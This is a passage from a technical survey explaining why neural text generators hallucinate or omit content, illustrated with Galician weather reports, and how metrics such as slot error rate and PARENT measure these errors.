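Thulke and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without the 3,328 examples that had passages attached, about 4 per cent of the total. The share of supported claims rose to 57 per cent. When they also removed 1,160 examples whose answers stayed close to a supplied text, the share fell back to 49 per cent.

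The comparison has some flaws. The program had also attached irrelevant passages to the examples, which may have taught the model to ignore its input, and some of the removed answers were well supported. GPT-4o scored the answers, and people only spot-checked the scores. But a different automatic checker found a similar improvement, with the share of answers containing no unsupported content rising from 6 to 34 per cent.

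### Patterns learned from other text

A network can also add unsupported content even if its reference texts contain none, because it has learned which facts usually occur together. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a table that lists a pneumonia patient's treatment as "antibiotics". A system writes that the patient was given amoxicillin. Doctors often prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia, so the statement is plausible, but the table does not name the drug.

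Duong and colleagues produced such errors deliberately by mixing two models. One had been fine-tuned on the task and could see the table. The other was the original pre-trained model, which could see only the words generated so far. The probability of each token was

(1 − α) × P(token | earlier words, table) + α × P(token | earlier words)

where α sets how often the system ignores the table. The results were fluent texts that contained both contradictions and unsupported additions. This shows that the mixture is enough to produce hallucinations, but not that real ones arise in this way. Some indirect support comes from the next step, in which Duong and colleagues trained models to prefer the human references to the spoiled texts. Faithfulness scores improved by up to 14 per cent over existing methods, which would be surprising if the artificial errors were nothing like real ones.

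Other researchers have looked for the same conflict inside a single model. A large language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. According to *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025), attention carries information from earlier tokens, including the input, to the position where the next token will go, while the feed-forward network works on each position separately and links familiar word patterns to likely continuations. Earlier research summarised in *InterpDetect* (2025) found that hallucinations often arise when the feed-forward networks in later layers contribute too much stored knowledge and attention gives too little weight to the supplied text.

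Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, tested this by changing a model's computation as it wrote. They isolated the part of each attention update that came from the supplied evidence, so they could weaken or strengthen it without changing anything else. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people had marked the hallucinations. Three small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, continued these texts from just before the marked hallucination.

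The models chose the supported fact about 62 per cent of the time when the evidence was intact, but between 8 and 14 per cent of the time when Chen and colleagues removed its contribution. When the researchers instead weakened the contribution of other parts of the prompt, the models kept nearly all the facts they had originally got right.

In the tested cases where a model preferred a wrong token, that token was typically more than 200 times as probable as the supported one. Adding the evidence's contribution at four times its strength raised the share of continuations with the supported fact from 28.8 to 57.5 per cent, while adding a random signal of the same size did not help. In the repaired cases, the information had reached the model but was too weak to determine the output. The remaining failures suggest that weak use of the evidence is only part of the problem, at least in models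 of this size.

Two further studies suggest that the balance between supplied text and stored knowledge can be shifted. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal state that controls whether it copies an answer from the supplied text or recalls one from training. The same direction worked for 27 kinds of fact, and copying was easier to induce than recall. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports that a model trained to stay close to its source relied more on the source and less on stored knowledge, and attributes the improvement mainly to the weaker influence of stored knowledge.

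Researchers can also trace the layer at which a wrong name first appears. Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, had models summarise English news in other languages. From one article about a Scottish Cup semi-final, the same model wrote "Scottish Cup semi-final" in German, "Scottish Cup final" in Hungarian and "Champions Cup semi-final" in Turkish. Ryu and colleagues converted the internal state at every layer into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there, and added up the probabilities of the tokens in each hallucinated name.

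The errors tended to emerge at about the same late layers as the summary and its translation, around layer 29 in one model with nine billion weights. Because those layers also produce the correct content, a developer probably couldn't remove hallucinations by switching off a separate faulty stage. However, the method is fairly crude because it counts fragments of a name at every position in the text, so it can't show exactly when the model selected the error.

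### An early word that commits the rest

During training, the network predicts each token of a reference text from the preceding tokens, all written by a person. When it generates a report, it predicts each token from the tokens it has already generated. This mismatch is called exposure bias. If one of the generated tokens is wrong, the network has to continue from an opening unlike those in its training data, and it predicts the next tokens as if that opening were correct.

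The words a model has already written can lead it to add content that the data do not support. This may have happened in the Galician forecast of showers "occasionally stormy and accompanied by hail", though nobody traced the probabilities behind it. After "accompanied by", the sentence needs a noun, and the usual candidates after "stormy" are hail, thunder and strong winds. If the table contains none of these, the model cannot finish the sentence faithfully.

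Sampling increases the risk of unsupported content because it sometimes selects an improbable token. If each token independently had a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error, a 40-token report would have a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Exposure bias would add further errors, since one error makes others more likely. Some systems are therefore designed to control hallucination word by word during generation.

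Generating text from left to right does not by itself explain why models add unsupported content. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that any set of probabilities for whole documents can also be expressed as next-token probabilities. A perfect network would therefore give "accompanied by" a low probability when the phrase has no good continuation. On this view, exposure bias results from imperfections in the network, and Kalai and Vempala accept that networks may have computational limits.

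The experiments described so far do not isolate exposure bias. Chen and colleagues kept the opening words fixed and varied the influence of the evidence, whereas a direct test would keep the table fixed and vary the opening words. One of their results suggests that a model can sometimes recover from a bad start. When the model preferred a token other than the expected one, 28.8 per cent of the continuations still stated the supported fact without any intervention, though some of these may only have worded the fact differently.

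The TGen results show that the choice among candidate texts also affects errors, but again mostly omissions. With the original training data and the same generator, picking the candidate that best matched the input cut total errors from 15.94 to 4.27 per cent, while additions rose from 0.06 to 0.14 per cent.

### Why a good predictor has to guess

The fourth explanation would apply even if the training texts were entirely true and the network had no technical faults. Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that each training document states at most one such fact, that all the documents are true, and that false statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones. They also assume that, after training, no unseen statement looks more likely to be true than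 another. The model writes without a prompt. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

h ≥ m − c − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

where:

- h is the rate at which the model generates hallucinations
- m is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents
- c is the model's miscalibration
- F/H is the ratio of true statements to possible false ones
- n is the number of training documents.

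The last two terms are small when the collection is large and the type of fact has many false alternatives. The hallucination rate of a well-calibrated model is then at least about equal to the share of facts seen only once.

Calibration here means that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in real text. If the model generates each statement in a group with the same probability, those statements should appear in real documents at that rate on average.

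Facts that appear only once in a collection of documents indicate how much remains unseen. Suppose 1,000 documents each state one fact, and 200 of these facts appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, the next document has about a 20 per cent chance of stating a fact that is not in the collection. About 20 per cent of a calibrated model's statements must therefore also be new. But the model cannot distinguish true new statements from false ones, and nearly all possible new statements are false.

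Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". They compare writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether an answer is valid. In the judging task, half the answers are valid and half are random errors, and the model accepts an answer if its own probability for it exceeds a threshold. The result is

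error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

Here V is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, E is the smallest number of wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.005. A calibrated model that misjudges 10 per cent of such answers must therefore give wrong answers at least 19.5 per cent of the time.

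Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

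### Objections to the statistical argument

The theorems do not show that hallucination is inevitable, although some critics of language models have concluded that it is. As Kalai and colleagues note, a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound does not apply to this program because it is not calibrated in the required sense. Their argument applies most directly to models straight after pre-training, which trains them to predict text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at that stage and less so after reinforcement learning.

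The bound also covers only some facts. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear many times in training or that follow a rule, such as those of arithmetic. Real articles tend to be listed in many places, yet models have invented references to articles. Those errors need another explanation, such as the model's limited capacity.

Another objection is that a fact in Kalai and Vempala's framework is simply a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents behind the training data (*Innovation*, 2026). If that distribution is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

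Kalai and Vempala's claim that calibrated models must hallucinate also seems to conflict with *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which treats confident hallucination as a form of miscalibration, but the two papers use "calibration" in different senses. Kalai and Vempala compare how often a model generates statements with how often those statements appear in real text, whereas Hu and colleagues ask whether a model's confidence matches its chance of being correct. A model that picks an unknown person's birthday at random could be calibrated in the first sense, but it is miscalibrated in the second if it states the date without any sign of doubt.

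When applied to reports and summaries, the statistical argument's largest limitation is that the facts are in the input. Kalai and Vempala write that there is "no clear statistical argument" for hallucination in this situation, because a system could check each text against the source and discard the faulty ones. The later formula leads to a similar conclusion, because if a model can reliably tell supported reports from unsupported ones, its misclassification rate is near zero and so is the lower bound on its error rate. Such a model may still make frequent errors, but the theorem does not show that they are unavoidable.

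A model may make errors even when its input contains all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it always answered two or three, though the right answer is one. A related model that spelled the word out letter by letter answered correctly. Summarising 96 cells involves similar counting, for example to decide whether showers affect "most of the region", so a weak model could make errors unrelated to rare facts.

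### What each cause predicts for a weather report

If divergent references cause the unsupported content, a system's additions should resemble those in its training texts. A network trained on forecasts that mention hail on a fifth of stormy days, regardless of what the table contains, should mention hail at a similar rate under sampling. Under greedy decoding it may never mention hail, because leaving it out is more probable, unless something else in the table or the sentence raises the odds. Correcting the training pairs so that each text matches its table should remove these additions. A language model that is only prompted, and was never trained on those forecasts, should not show the same pattern.

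A model that relies on stored patterns should add a rare event when the data contain a common one that it usually accompanies, such as hail with storms or gusts with wind. ChatGPT wrote "occasionally gusting higher" from data with no field for gusts, which fits this prediction. The same patterns should also cause contradictions on unusual days. If the table has snow on the coast in June, the text may report rain instead. A developer could test this by changing one cell to an improbable value and checking whether the report changes with it.

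If exposure bias causes the additions, they should depend on the words that precede them. They should cluster after phrases that need completing, such as "accompanied by" or "especially in", and vary between runs on the same table. If the developer forces the model to begin the report differently, the addition should often disappear.

The statistical argument predicts few errors about the contents of a complete table. It applies when the prompt asks for something the table lacks, such as the date of the last comparable storm in a small town. Similarly, when a cell is empty, a model trained on tests that reward guessing may fill in a likely temperature when it should write that the reading is missing.

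Any of the first three causes could explain the Galician hail. To tell them apart, a developer could separately test the effects of retraining the network on corrected pairs, increasing the table's influence within the network, and forcing a different opening, counting how often hail still appears after each change.

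## Why models leave content out

A readable report on the 96 Galician cells has to leave most of them out, so a missing cell is a fault only if readers needed it. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records, gives each sentence of a record separate scores for salience and coverage. Salience is the probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content in a summary, given the rest of the record. Coverage is 0 if a particular summary leaves the content out, 1 if it reflects the content indirectly and 2 if it states the content directly. An omission is content with high salience and low coverage.

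In a weather table, morning mist in one of 32 zones would usually have low salience, while a storm there would have high salience. A report could leave out either without stating anything false. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can be fully supported by its source and still lack a condition or quantity that the meaning depends on.

An end-to-end network has no separate selection stage to inspect, so good selection and accidental loss look alike from outside.

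### The most probable text is often too short

Each extra token lowers a text's probability by multiplying it by a factor below 1. Suppose one weather report covers rain, wind and temperature in twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Its total probability is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Another report, "Rain in the north.", has five tokens, counting the full stop, each with a probability of 0.7. Its total probability is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. A search for the most probable text would choose the shorter report, which leaves out wind and temperature, even though each of its tokens is less probable than any token in the longer one.

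The extreme case of omission is an empty translation, which consists only of the end marker. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often translation networks gave this output the highest probability. Beam search can miss the most probable translation because it discards most candidates along the way, so they wrote a search that always finds it. Their search starts from the result of a beam search, then tries other openings one by one and abandons an opening once its probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far. This is safe because adding words can only lower the probability.

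Stahlberg and Byrne found that a model's most probable German translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of 2,169 English sentences. With a stronger network, the figure was 25.8 per cent. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty. Setting a minimum length did not solve the problem. When they required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still less than half as long.

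Ordinary beam search with a beam of ten never produced an empty translation, and its output was about as long as the references. This was only because it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7 per cent of sentences. Widening the beam to improve translations can therefore make them shorter. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, shows this for an English-German system whose quality peaked at a beam of ten and fell with wider beams as its translations became shorter than the references.

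Better training would not necessarily remove the preference for empty texts. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfect model can have it if the training data contain a few faulty examples. Suppose one in 1,000 weather reports in a collection is blank because of a recording fault, and meteorologists could describe a given day in 10,000 equally likely ways. Each good report then has a probability of about 0.0001, while the blank one has a probability of 0.001, making it ten times as probable as any other single text.

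The most probable translation is more likely to be empty when the sentence is long, because the probability is divided among more possible translations. In a Chinese-English system that Yoshida and colleagues tested, the probability of an empty translation fell as sentences grew longer, but not fast enough to offset the growing number of good translations. They also found that an empty answer was the most probable one for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 prompts given to LLaMA, a language model with seven billion weights. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16 and 7.7 per cent.

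Most current systems escape this problem because they sample and so do not look for the most probable text. In the example above, sampling would return the blank report about once in 1,000 runs. Developers who still use beam search usually correct the score for length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

score(text) = (1 / Lᵅ) × (sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities)

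where L is the number of tokens and α lies between 0.6 and 1. With α = 1, the twenty-token report scores −0.11 and the five-token report −0.36, so the longer one wins. When Stahlberg and Byrne combined this correction with their exact search, the translations came out at roughly the right length but scored slightly below those of plain beam search. They concluded that the correction hides the fault in the model without repairing it. *LBR* (2026) describes a remedy that starts earlier. An excess of short training examples can also cause the bias, so developers can select examples with a more even spread of lengths.

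Length bias is therefore a weak explanation for omissions by today's chat systems. It matters more for smaller systems that use beam search, such as the Galician one, although a beam of four misses most of the shortest candidates.

### Keeping a record of what the text has covered

At each step, attention assigns a weight to every part of the input, and in the translation systems described here those weights add up to 1. The network can finish without ever giving some parts a large weight. Older statistical translation systems tracked which source words they had translated and stopped once they had covered them all, but a neural system stops when it generates the end marker, even if it has left out part of the source.

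Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*, gave a neural system a softer version of the checklist, called a coverage vector. After the system has written i words, the coverage of source word j is

C(i, j) = C(i − 1, j) + a(i, j) / Φ(j)

Here a(i, j) is the attention source word j received during step i, and Φ(j) is the number of output words that word j should produce. The running totals start at zero. The network receives them as an extra input when it computes the next attention weights, so it can learn to attend more to source words that have received too little attention.

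Suppose an input has three cells and each should produce one word. The attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at the first step and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at the second. These weights add up to a coverage vector of 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first cell has received more than its share of attention and the other two have received little.

Tu and colleagues tested the idea on translation from Chinese to English. Their best version updated the record with a small trained network instead of a simple sum. Two people checked translations of 200 sentences and found that the share of source words left untranslated fell from 25.0 to 16.7 per cent, and the share translated more than once fell from 4.5 to 2.7 per cent.

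One of their examples shows why attention is an imperfect measure of coverage. A Chinese sentence said that the basketball player Jordan averaged 24.3 points, mentioned surgery, and said that the team had won four games and lost eight in the meantime. The original system left out the team's results. The system with coverage attended to those words but translated them as "with a team in the period of 4 to 8", from which a reader could not tell who won.

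See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, adapted the method to news summaries. Their coverage vector c is the plain sum of all earlier attention weights, and they added a penalty to the training procedure at every step:

penalty = Σ min(aᵢ, cᵢ)

where the sum runs over all parts of the input. In the three-cell example, a third step with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would return to the first cell and incur a penalty of 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0. Weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 would move on to the others and incur only 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6.

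The coverage penalty used by See and colleagues discourages repetition and almost eliminated it from their summaries. They deliberately did not require the network to attend to every part of the input, because a summary should not cover its source evenly. A system with a "coverage mechanism" may therefore repeat itself less and still omit important facts.

Stricter methods exist for cases where someone has already chosen the facts to include. Osuji and colleagues describe systems that generate several candidate texts and favour those with the fewest missing values, and others that track which required words have appeared so far. Neither approach helps a system select which of 96 cells to mention.

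A model can also omit content after processing it. Ryu and colleagues extended their layer-by-layer analysis to names that appeared in a reference summary but not in the model's summary. The omissions, like the hallucinations, tended to arise in the same late layers as the summary itself. This suggests that the model sometimes had the missing name available but gave other words a higher probability, although the measure is also crude for omissions.

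### Omissions learned from the training texts

In experiments with restaurant descriptions, Dušek and colleagues showed that a network trained on incomplete reference texts learns to write incomplete texts. If writers leave the price out of a quarter of their descriptions for no visible reason, the network learns to omit it equally often.

The training procedure also cannot distinguish careless omissions from sensible ones. If one forecaster skips a zone because its weather is unremarkable and another forgets it, the network gets the same signal from both. *OmitEHR* has a related weakness. It learns salience from summaries written by clinicians, so it will treat anything they habitually forgot as unimportant.

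Models are especially likely to omit rare values because these contribute little to the total penalty. Suppose "fog banks" should appear in three of 3,000 training reports, and the network gives the phrase a probability of 0.01 each time. The three mistakes add 3 × 4.6 = 13.8 to the total, or less than 0.005 per report. Training can reduce the total more by improving predictions of phrases that appear every day. In a weather report, however, the rare conditions are often the ones people need to know about.

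See and colleagues found a version of this error in their basic summariser, which often replaced an uncommon word with a more familiar one. In one article, Nigeria's new president was confident he could "thwart criminals", but in the summary he was confident he could "destabilize nigeria's economy". Losing the rare word also produced a hallucination. Allowing the network to copy words directly from the article prevented most such errors. A weather-report generator that wrote "cloudy" for a cell containing "fog banks" would likewise both omit content and hallucinate.

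Training texts can also lead a model to favor content in certain positions. See and colleagues got better scores when they gave their system only the first 400 tokens of each news article than when they gave it 800, partly because journalists put the most important news first. Favoring the beginning is useful for news, but a weather table may list its zones alphabetically, so the first zone isn't necessarily the most important.

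### Long inputs and short summaries

Large language models can take in long documents but do not use every part equally well. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a pattern known as "lost in the middle". In question-answering tests published in 2023, models were more accurate when the relevant passage came at the beginning or end of the input than when it came in the middle.

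The position of content in the source can have only a small effect on summaries. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how similar summaries were to each third of their source. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Only 4 to 8 per cent of summaries were at least 5 per cent more similar to the beginning than to the middle. However, these scores measure general similarity, which can change little when a summary omits a vital fact.

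*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 14 billion weights on summarising 1,049 legal opinions and 40 scientific articles. Another language model split the important arguments in each document into single facts, and a judge model labelled each fact as conveyed, misstated or missing in the summary. The summaries omitted 28 to 56 per cent of the facts and misstated 0.2 to 5.7 per cent, depending on the model, the collection and the judge.

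This shows that these models were far more likely to drop an important fact than to garble it. It does not show that omissions were ten times as common as hallucinations, because the procedure started from a list of important facts and could not detect invented statements about anything else.

The models left out more of the important content when it made up less of the source. Sentences containing arguments made up 8 per cent of the legal opinions and 74 per cent of the scientific articles. GPT-4o judged coverage, and the best model averaged 0.68 on a sample of 100 opinions and 0.80 on the articles. Human summaries scored 0.99 on the opinions and 0.84 on the articles. The near-perfect score on the opinions is unsurprising, since the human summaries determined which arguments counted as important. The articles give a fairer comparison, and the best model came close to the human writers on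 them.

In the legal opinions, summaries tended to cover fewer of the important arguments when those arguments came later on average. The effect was weak to moderate, with correlations from −0.09 to −0.37 depending on the model, the judge and the set of opinions, and not all were statistically significant. Position had no consistent effect in the articles. Models also covered a court's conclusions better than the issues and reasons behind them, even when Elaraby and Litman accounted for length and position. So the kind of content matters too, and moving a neglected passage to the top of the document might not be enough to get it into the summary.

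A developer could test whether position causes omissions in weather reports by shuffling the 32 zones in the table and generating the report again. Position is the cause if the report omits a storm only when its zone is in the middle of the table, but not if it omits the storm wherever the zone appears.

A request for brevity can itself force omissions. If a user asks for one short sentence about a day with a storm in the south, fog on the coast and frost at night, even a perfect system would have to omit a hazard. Elaraby and Litman largely avoided this problem by asking models for summaries as long as the human ones or, for the articles, as long as the longest of three human summaries. Because the target length for each document was fixed, the results do not show how quickly models drop important facts as the limit gets tighter.

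### Fewer hallucinations can mean more omissions

A method that reduces hallucination by removing doubtful statements will usually remove some correct ones as well, which can cause omissions. A system could avoid hallucinations entirely by writing nothing, or avoid omissions by listing every cell in the input table, but neither report would be useful.

In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce this loss using WikiBio, a collection of 728,321 tables of biographical facts, each paired with the first sentence of the person's Wikipedia article. About 62 per cent of these sentences contain information missing from their tables. For example, Kian Emadi's table shows that he was a track rider, but the sentence adds a nationality and a date of birth.

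The simplest remedy is to delete unsupported words from the reference texts before training, but this leaves broken sentences. Rebuffel and colleagues instead kept each sentence whole and labelled its words. Their program gave each noun, adjective and number a score of 1 if it appeared in the table. Otherwise, the score depended on how often the word occurred alongside the same table entry elsewhere in the collection. The program then averaged the scores within each short statement and labelled all the statement's words as supported if the average was above 0.4.

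They trained a network with three parallel branches, one for content, one for hallucination and one for fluency. The network combines the branches' internal states as a weighted sum before it chooses a word:

state = w₁ × content + w₂ × hallucination + w₃ × fluency

During training, the content, hallucination and fluency branches had weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 for a supported word, and 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for an unsupported one. The content branch therefore learned from supported words, the hallucination branch from unsupported words, and the fluency branch from complete sentences. To generate new text, the developer sets the weights by hand. Rebuffel and colleagues used 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.

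| Texts | Words labelled unsupported (%) | Average length (words) | Judged fully factual (%) | Table cells mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | 23.82 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 4.47 |
| Hierarchical network | 10.10 | 16.8 | 55.0 | 4.45 |
| Standard network | 4.20 | 13.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Three-branch network | 1.43 | 14.6 | 76.6 | 4.46 |
| Standard network, filtered training texts | 0.74 | 12.0 | 86.1 | 4.07 |

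The three-branch network reduced unsupported words to 1.43 per cent, compared with 10.10 per cent for the worst system. Filtering reduced them further, to 0.74 per cent, but its texts were the shortest and mentioned about 9 per cent fewer cells than the three-branch network's. The table for Wayne Dynes lists a date of birth and the occupations of professor, historian and encyclopedist, but the filtered system wrote only that Dynes "is a professor". The three-branch network included the date and more of the occupations, but it also called Dynes American, which the table does not state.

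The percentages of unsupported words need some caution, because the same program labelled the training texts and counted the errors. Rebuffel and colleagues compared its labels with human judgements and found that it had caught only 60 per cent of the hallucinated words, so the true rates are probably higher. The human ratings in the last two columns do not depend on the program, and they support the same ranking.

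Changing the branch weights shows the trade-off within a single network. An automatic score measured precision, which falls when a text adds unsupported words, and recall, which falls when it leaves content out. With the hallucination branch switched off, precision was 80.4 per cent and recall was 45.0 per cent. Raising the branch's weight to 0.1 lowered precision to 79.0 but increased recall to 46.4. At 0.2, both fell, precision to 73.0 and recall to 45.8, so allowing more unsupported wording no longer increased the content covered.

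A method can reduce both hallucination and omission. Rebuffel and colleagues also trained their systems on ToTTo, a collection of Wikipedia tables with noisier sentences. Judges found 55.9 per cent of the three-branch network's texts fully factual, compared with 50.0 per cent with filtering and 20.6 per cent for the standard network. The three-branch network also mentioned 3.61 cells per text, compared with 2.71 with filtering and 2.82 for the standard network. By making better use of the training data, it improved both faithfulness and coverage, whereas filtering improved faithfulness but slightly reduced coverage.

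Forcing a model to cover more can make its output longer and lower its quality. Tu and colleagues' coverage model wrote longer translations of long sentences, which those sentences needed. A weather report that had to mention every field would also be longer. At only three words per cell, 96 cells would take 288 words, while MeteoGalicia's descriptions average 186 characters. Even in translation, where the output should cover everything, *M^2PO* (2025) notes that forcing a closer match between source and output words often lowers overall quality.

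Longer output may also contain more hallucinations. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) examined summaries of Wikipedia articles and found that, for three models, faithfulness declined towards the end of the summary, whatever the length of the article. A fourth model, Mistral, did not show the same consistent decline in its short summaries. If a rule for completeness adds sentences at the end of a summary, they will fall where most of these models were least reliable.

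More recent models show a similar tension. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 75.8 per cent for completeness, compared with 71.7 per cent for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, but its summaries were less faithful. The reasoning version of another model, Qwen3-235B, scored 93.9 per cent for faithfulness, compared with 95.3 per cent for the ordinary version. The losses in faithfulness are small, and the DeepSeek scores suggest that omission was still the larger problem, since even DeepSeek-R1's summaries left out about a quarter of the key content.

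## Matching values: a detector for weather descriptions

A change to a system can reduce hallucinations but increase omissions, so a developer has to count both. The simplest way is to compare the values in the input with the values in the generated text.

### Slot error rate

Researchers who build dialogue systems call each field of the input, such as price or area, a slot. The slot error rate is

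slot error rate = (missing values + added values + wrong values) / number of slots in the input

Dušek and colleagues used this error rate for restaurant descriptions. Suppose the input gives a name (Blue Spice), a type (pub), an area (riverside) and a price (low), and the text is "Blue Spice is a family-friendly pub in the city centre." The price is missing, "family-friendly" is added and the area is wrong. That makes three errors for four input values, so the rate is 3/4, or 75 per cent.

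Published versions differ in which errors they count. *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wen, Gašić and colleagues, 2015) counts only missing and redundant slots. Its system wrote placeholders that a program later replaced with real values, so exact matching was enough to find them. Exact matching did not work for yes-or-no slots, such as whether a hotel accepts dogs, because these have no value to replace. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* and *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* (2019) also count repeated values as errors. The second paper notes that the rate can exceed 1. For example, a text with three errors and an input of two slots would score 1.5.

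When a system can phrase values freely, someone has to list the ways to express each one. Dušek and colleagues' search patterns misjudged about a fifth of the human descriptions but only two of 400 system outputs, because the systems stuck to common phrases. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) describes a similar tool that took dozens of hours to write and, on three collections, identified errors about as well as people did.

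Such scripts can still make a system look more accurate than it is. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, pattern matching found no errors in any text by TUDA, a system with handwritten templates. Crowd workers judged only 74 per cent of its texts perfect and reported added information in 19 per cent. Neither method's result is very reliable, because nobody checked the workers' answers and the patterns probably suited TUDA's repetitive wording.

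For weather reports, the larger problem is that the slot error rate counts every slot the text omits as an error. A description that correctly conveyed ten of the 96 Galician cells, and added nothing, would have an error rate of 86/96, or about 90 per cent.

### PARENT

In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) proposed PARENT, a score that compares a text with both the table and a reference text. They designed it for collections such as WikiBio, whose references often contain facts that the tables lack.

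PARENT works on phrases of one to four consecutive words. In its simpler version, each phrase g has a table support w(g), which is the share of its words that occur anywhere in the table. Precision is the average credit of the phrases in the generated text:

precision = Σ count(g) × [p(g) + (1 − p(g)) × w(g)] / Σ count(g)

Here count(g) is the number of times the phrase g occurs in the text, and p(g) is the share of those occurrences that the reference matches. A phrase found in the reference gets full credit, and any other phrase gets credit only to the extent that the table supports it.

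Recall has two parts. The first runs over the phrases in the reference:

recall against reference = Σ match(g) × w(g) / Σ count in reference(g) × w(g)

where match(g) is the smaller of the phrase's counts in the two texts. Because of the weight w(g), a system loses nothing for leaving out details that the reference writer added. The other part takes each table entry, finds the share of its words that the text contains in the same order, and averages these shares over all entries. The two are then combined:

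recall = (recall against reference)^(1 − λ) × (recall against table)^λ

PARENT = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The setting λ determines the weight given to covering the table relative to matching the reference. Precision and recall against the reference are geometric means over the four phrase lengths.

One of Dhingra and colleagues' examples concerns Michael Dahlquist, a drummer born in Seattle. The reference calls him a drummer "in the Seattle band Silkworm", but the table does not mention the band. They compared three possible texts using PARENT and two older scores, BLEU and ROUGE, which measure only the overlap with the reference:

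| What the text says after the dates | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false text first, and ROUGE ranks the most informative one last. PARENT puts all three in the right order.

To test the score on a larger scale, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 human choices between pairs of texts about 1,100 tables. Across four very different kinds of system, PARENT's correlation with the human ranking was 0.91, compared with 0.55 for BLEU and 0.52 for ROUGE. Among 13 versions of one system, the correlations were 0.76 for PARENT, 0.41 for BLEU and −0.59 for ROUGE, so a developer who tuned that system by ROUGE would tend to choose a worse version. On single pairs of texts, however, PARENT agreed with people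 only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A forecaster therefore can't use it to decide whether a particular report is safe to publish, though it can help to rank systems.

PARENT would also miss some invented hail. Dhingra and colleagues assume that a system is unlikely to invent the same detail as the reference writer, so they count any match with the reference as correct. This assumption fails if a network has learned to add hail from references that mention hail when their tables don't. If the table contains only showers and the system writes "showers, hail", precision over single words is 1 if the reference also mentions hail and 0.5 if it does not, although the hallucination is the same.

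The table support also ignores which cell a word came from. If a report puts the morning's rain at night, all its weather words still occur in the table.

Recall against the table has the same problem as the slot error rate, because it rewards a text for covering every entry. *ToTTo* (2020), which introduced the Wikipedia tables that Rebuffel and colleagues used, changes this recall to count only cells marked as relevant, but the Galician tables have no such marks.

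### The Galician tables and the system

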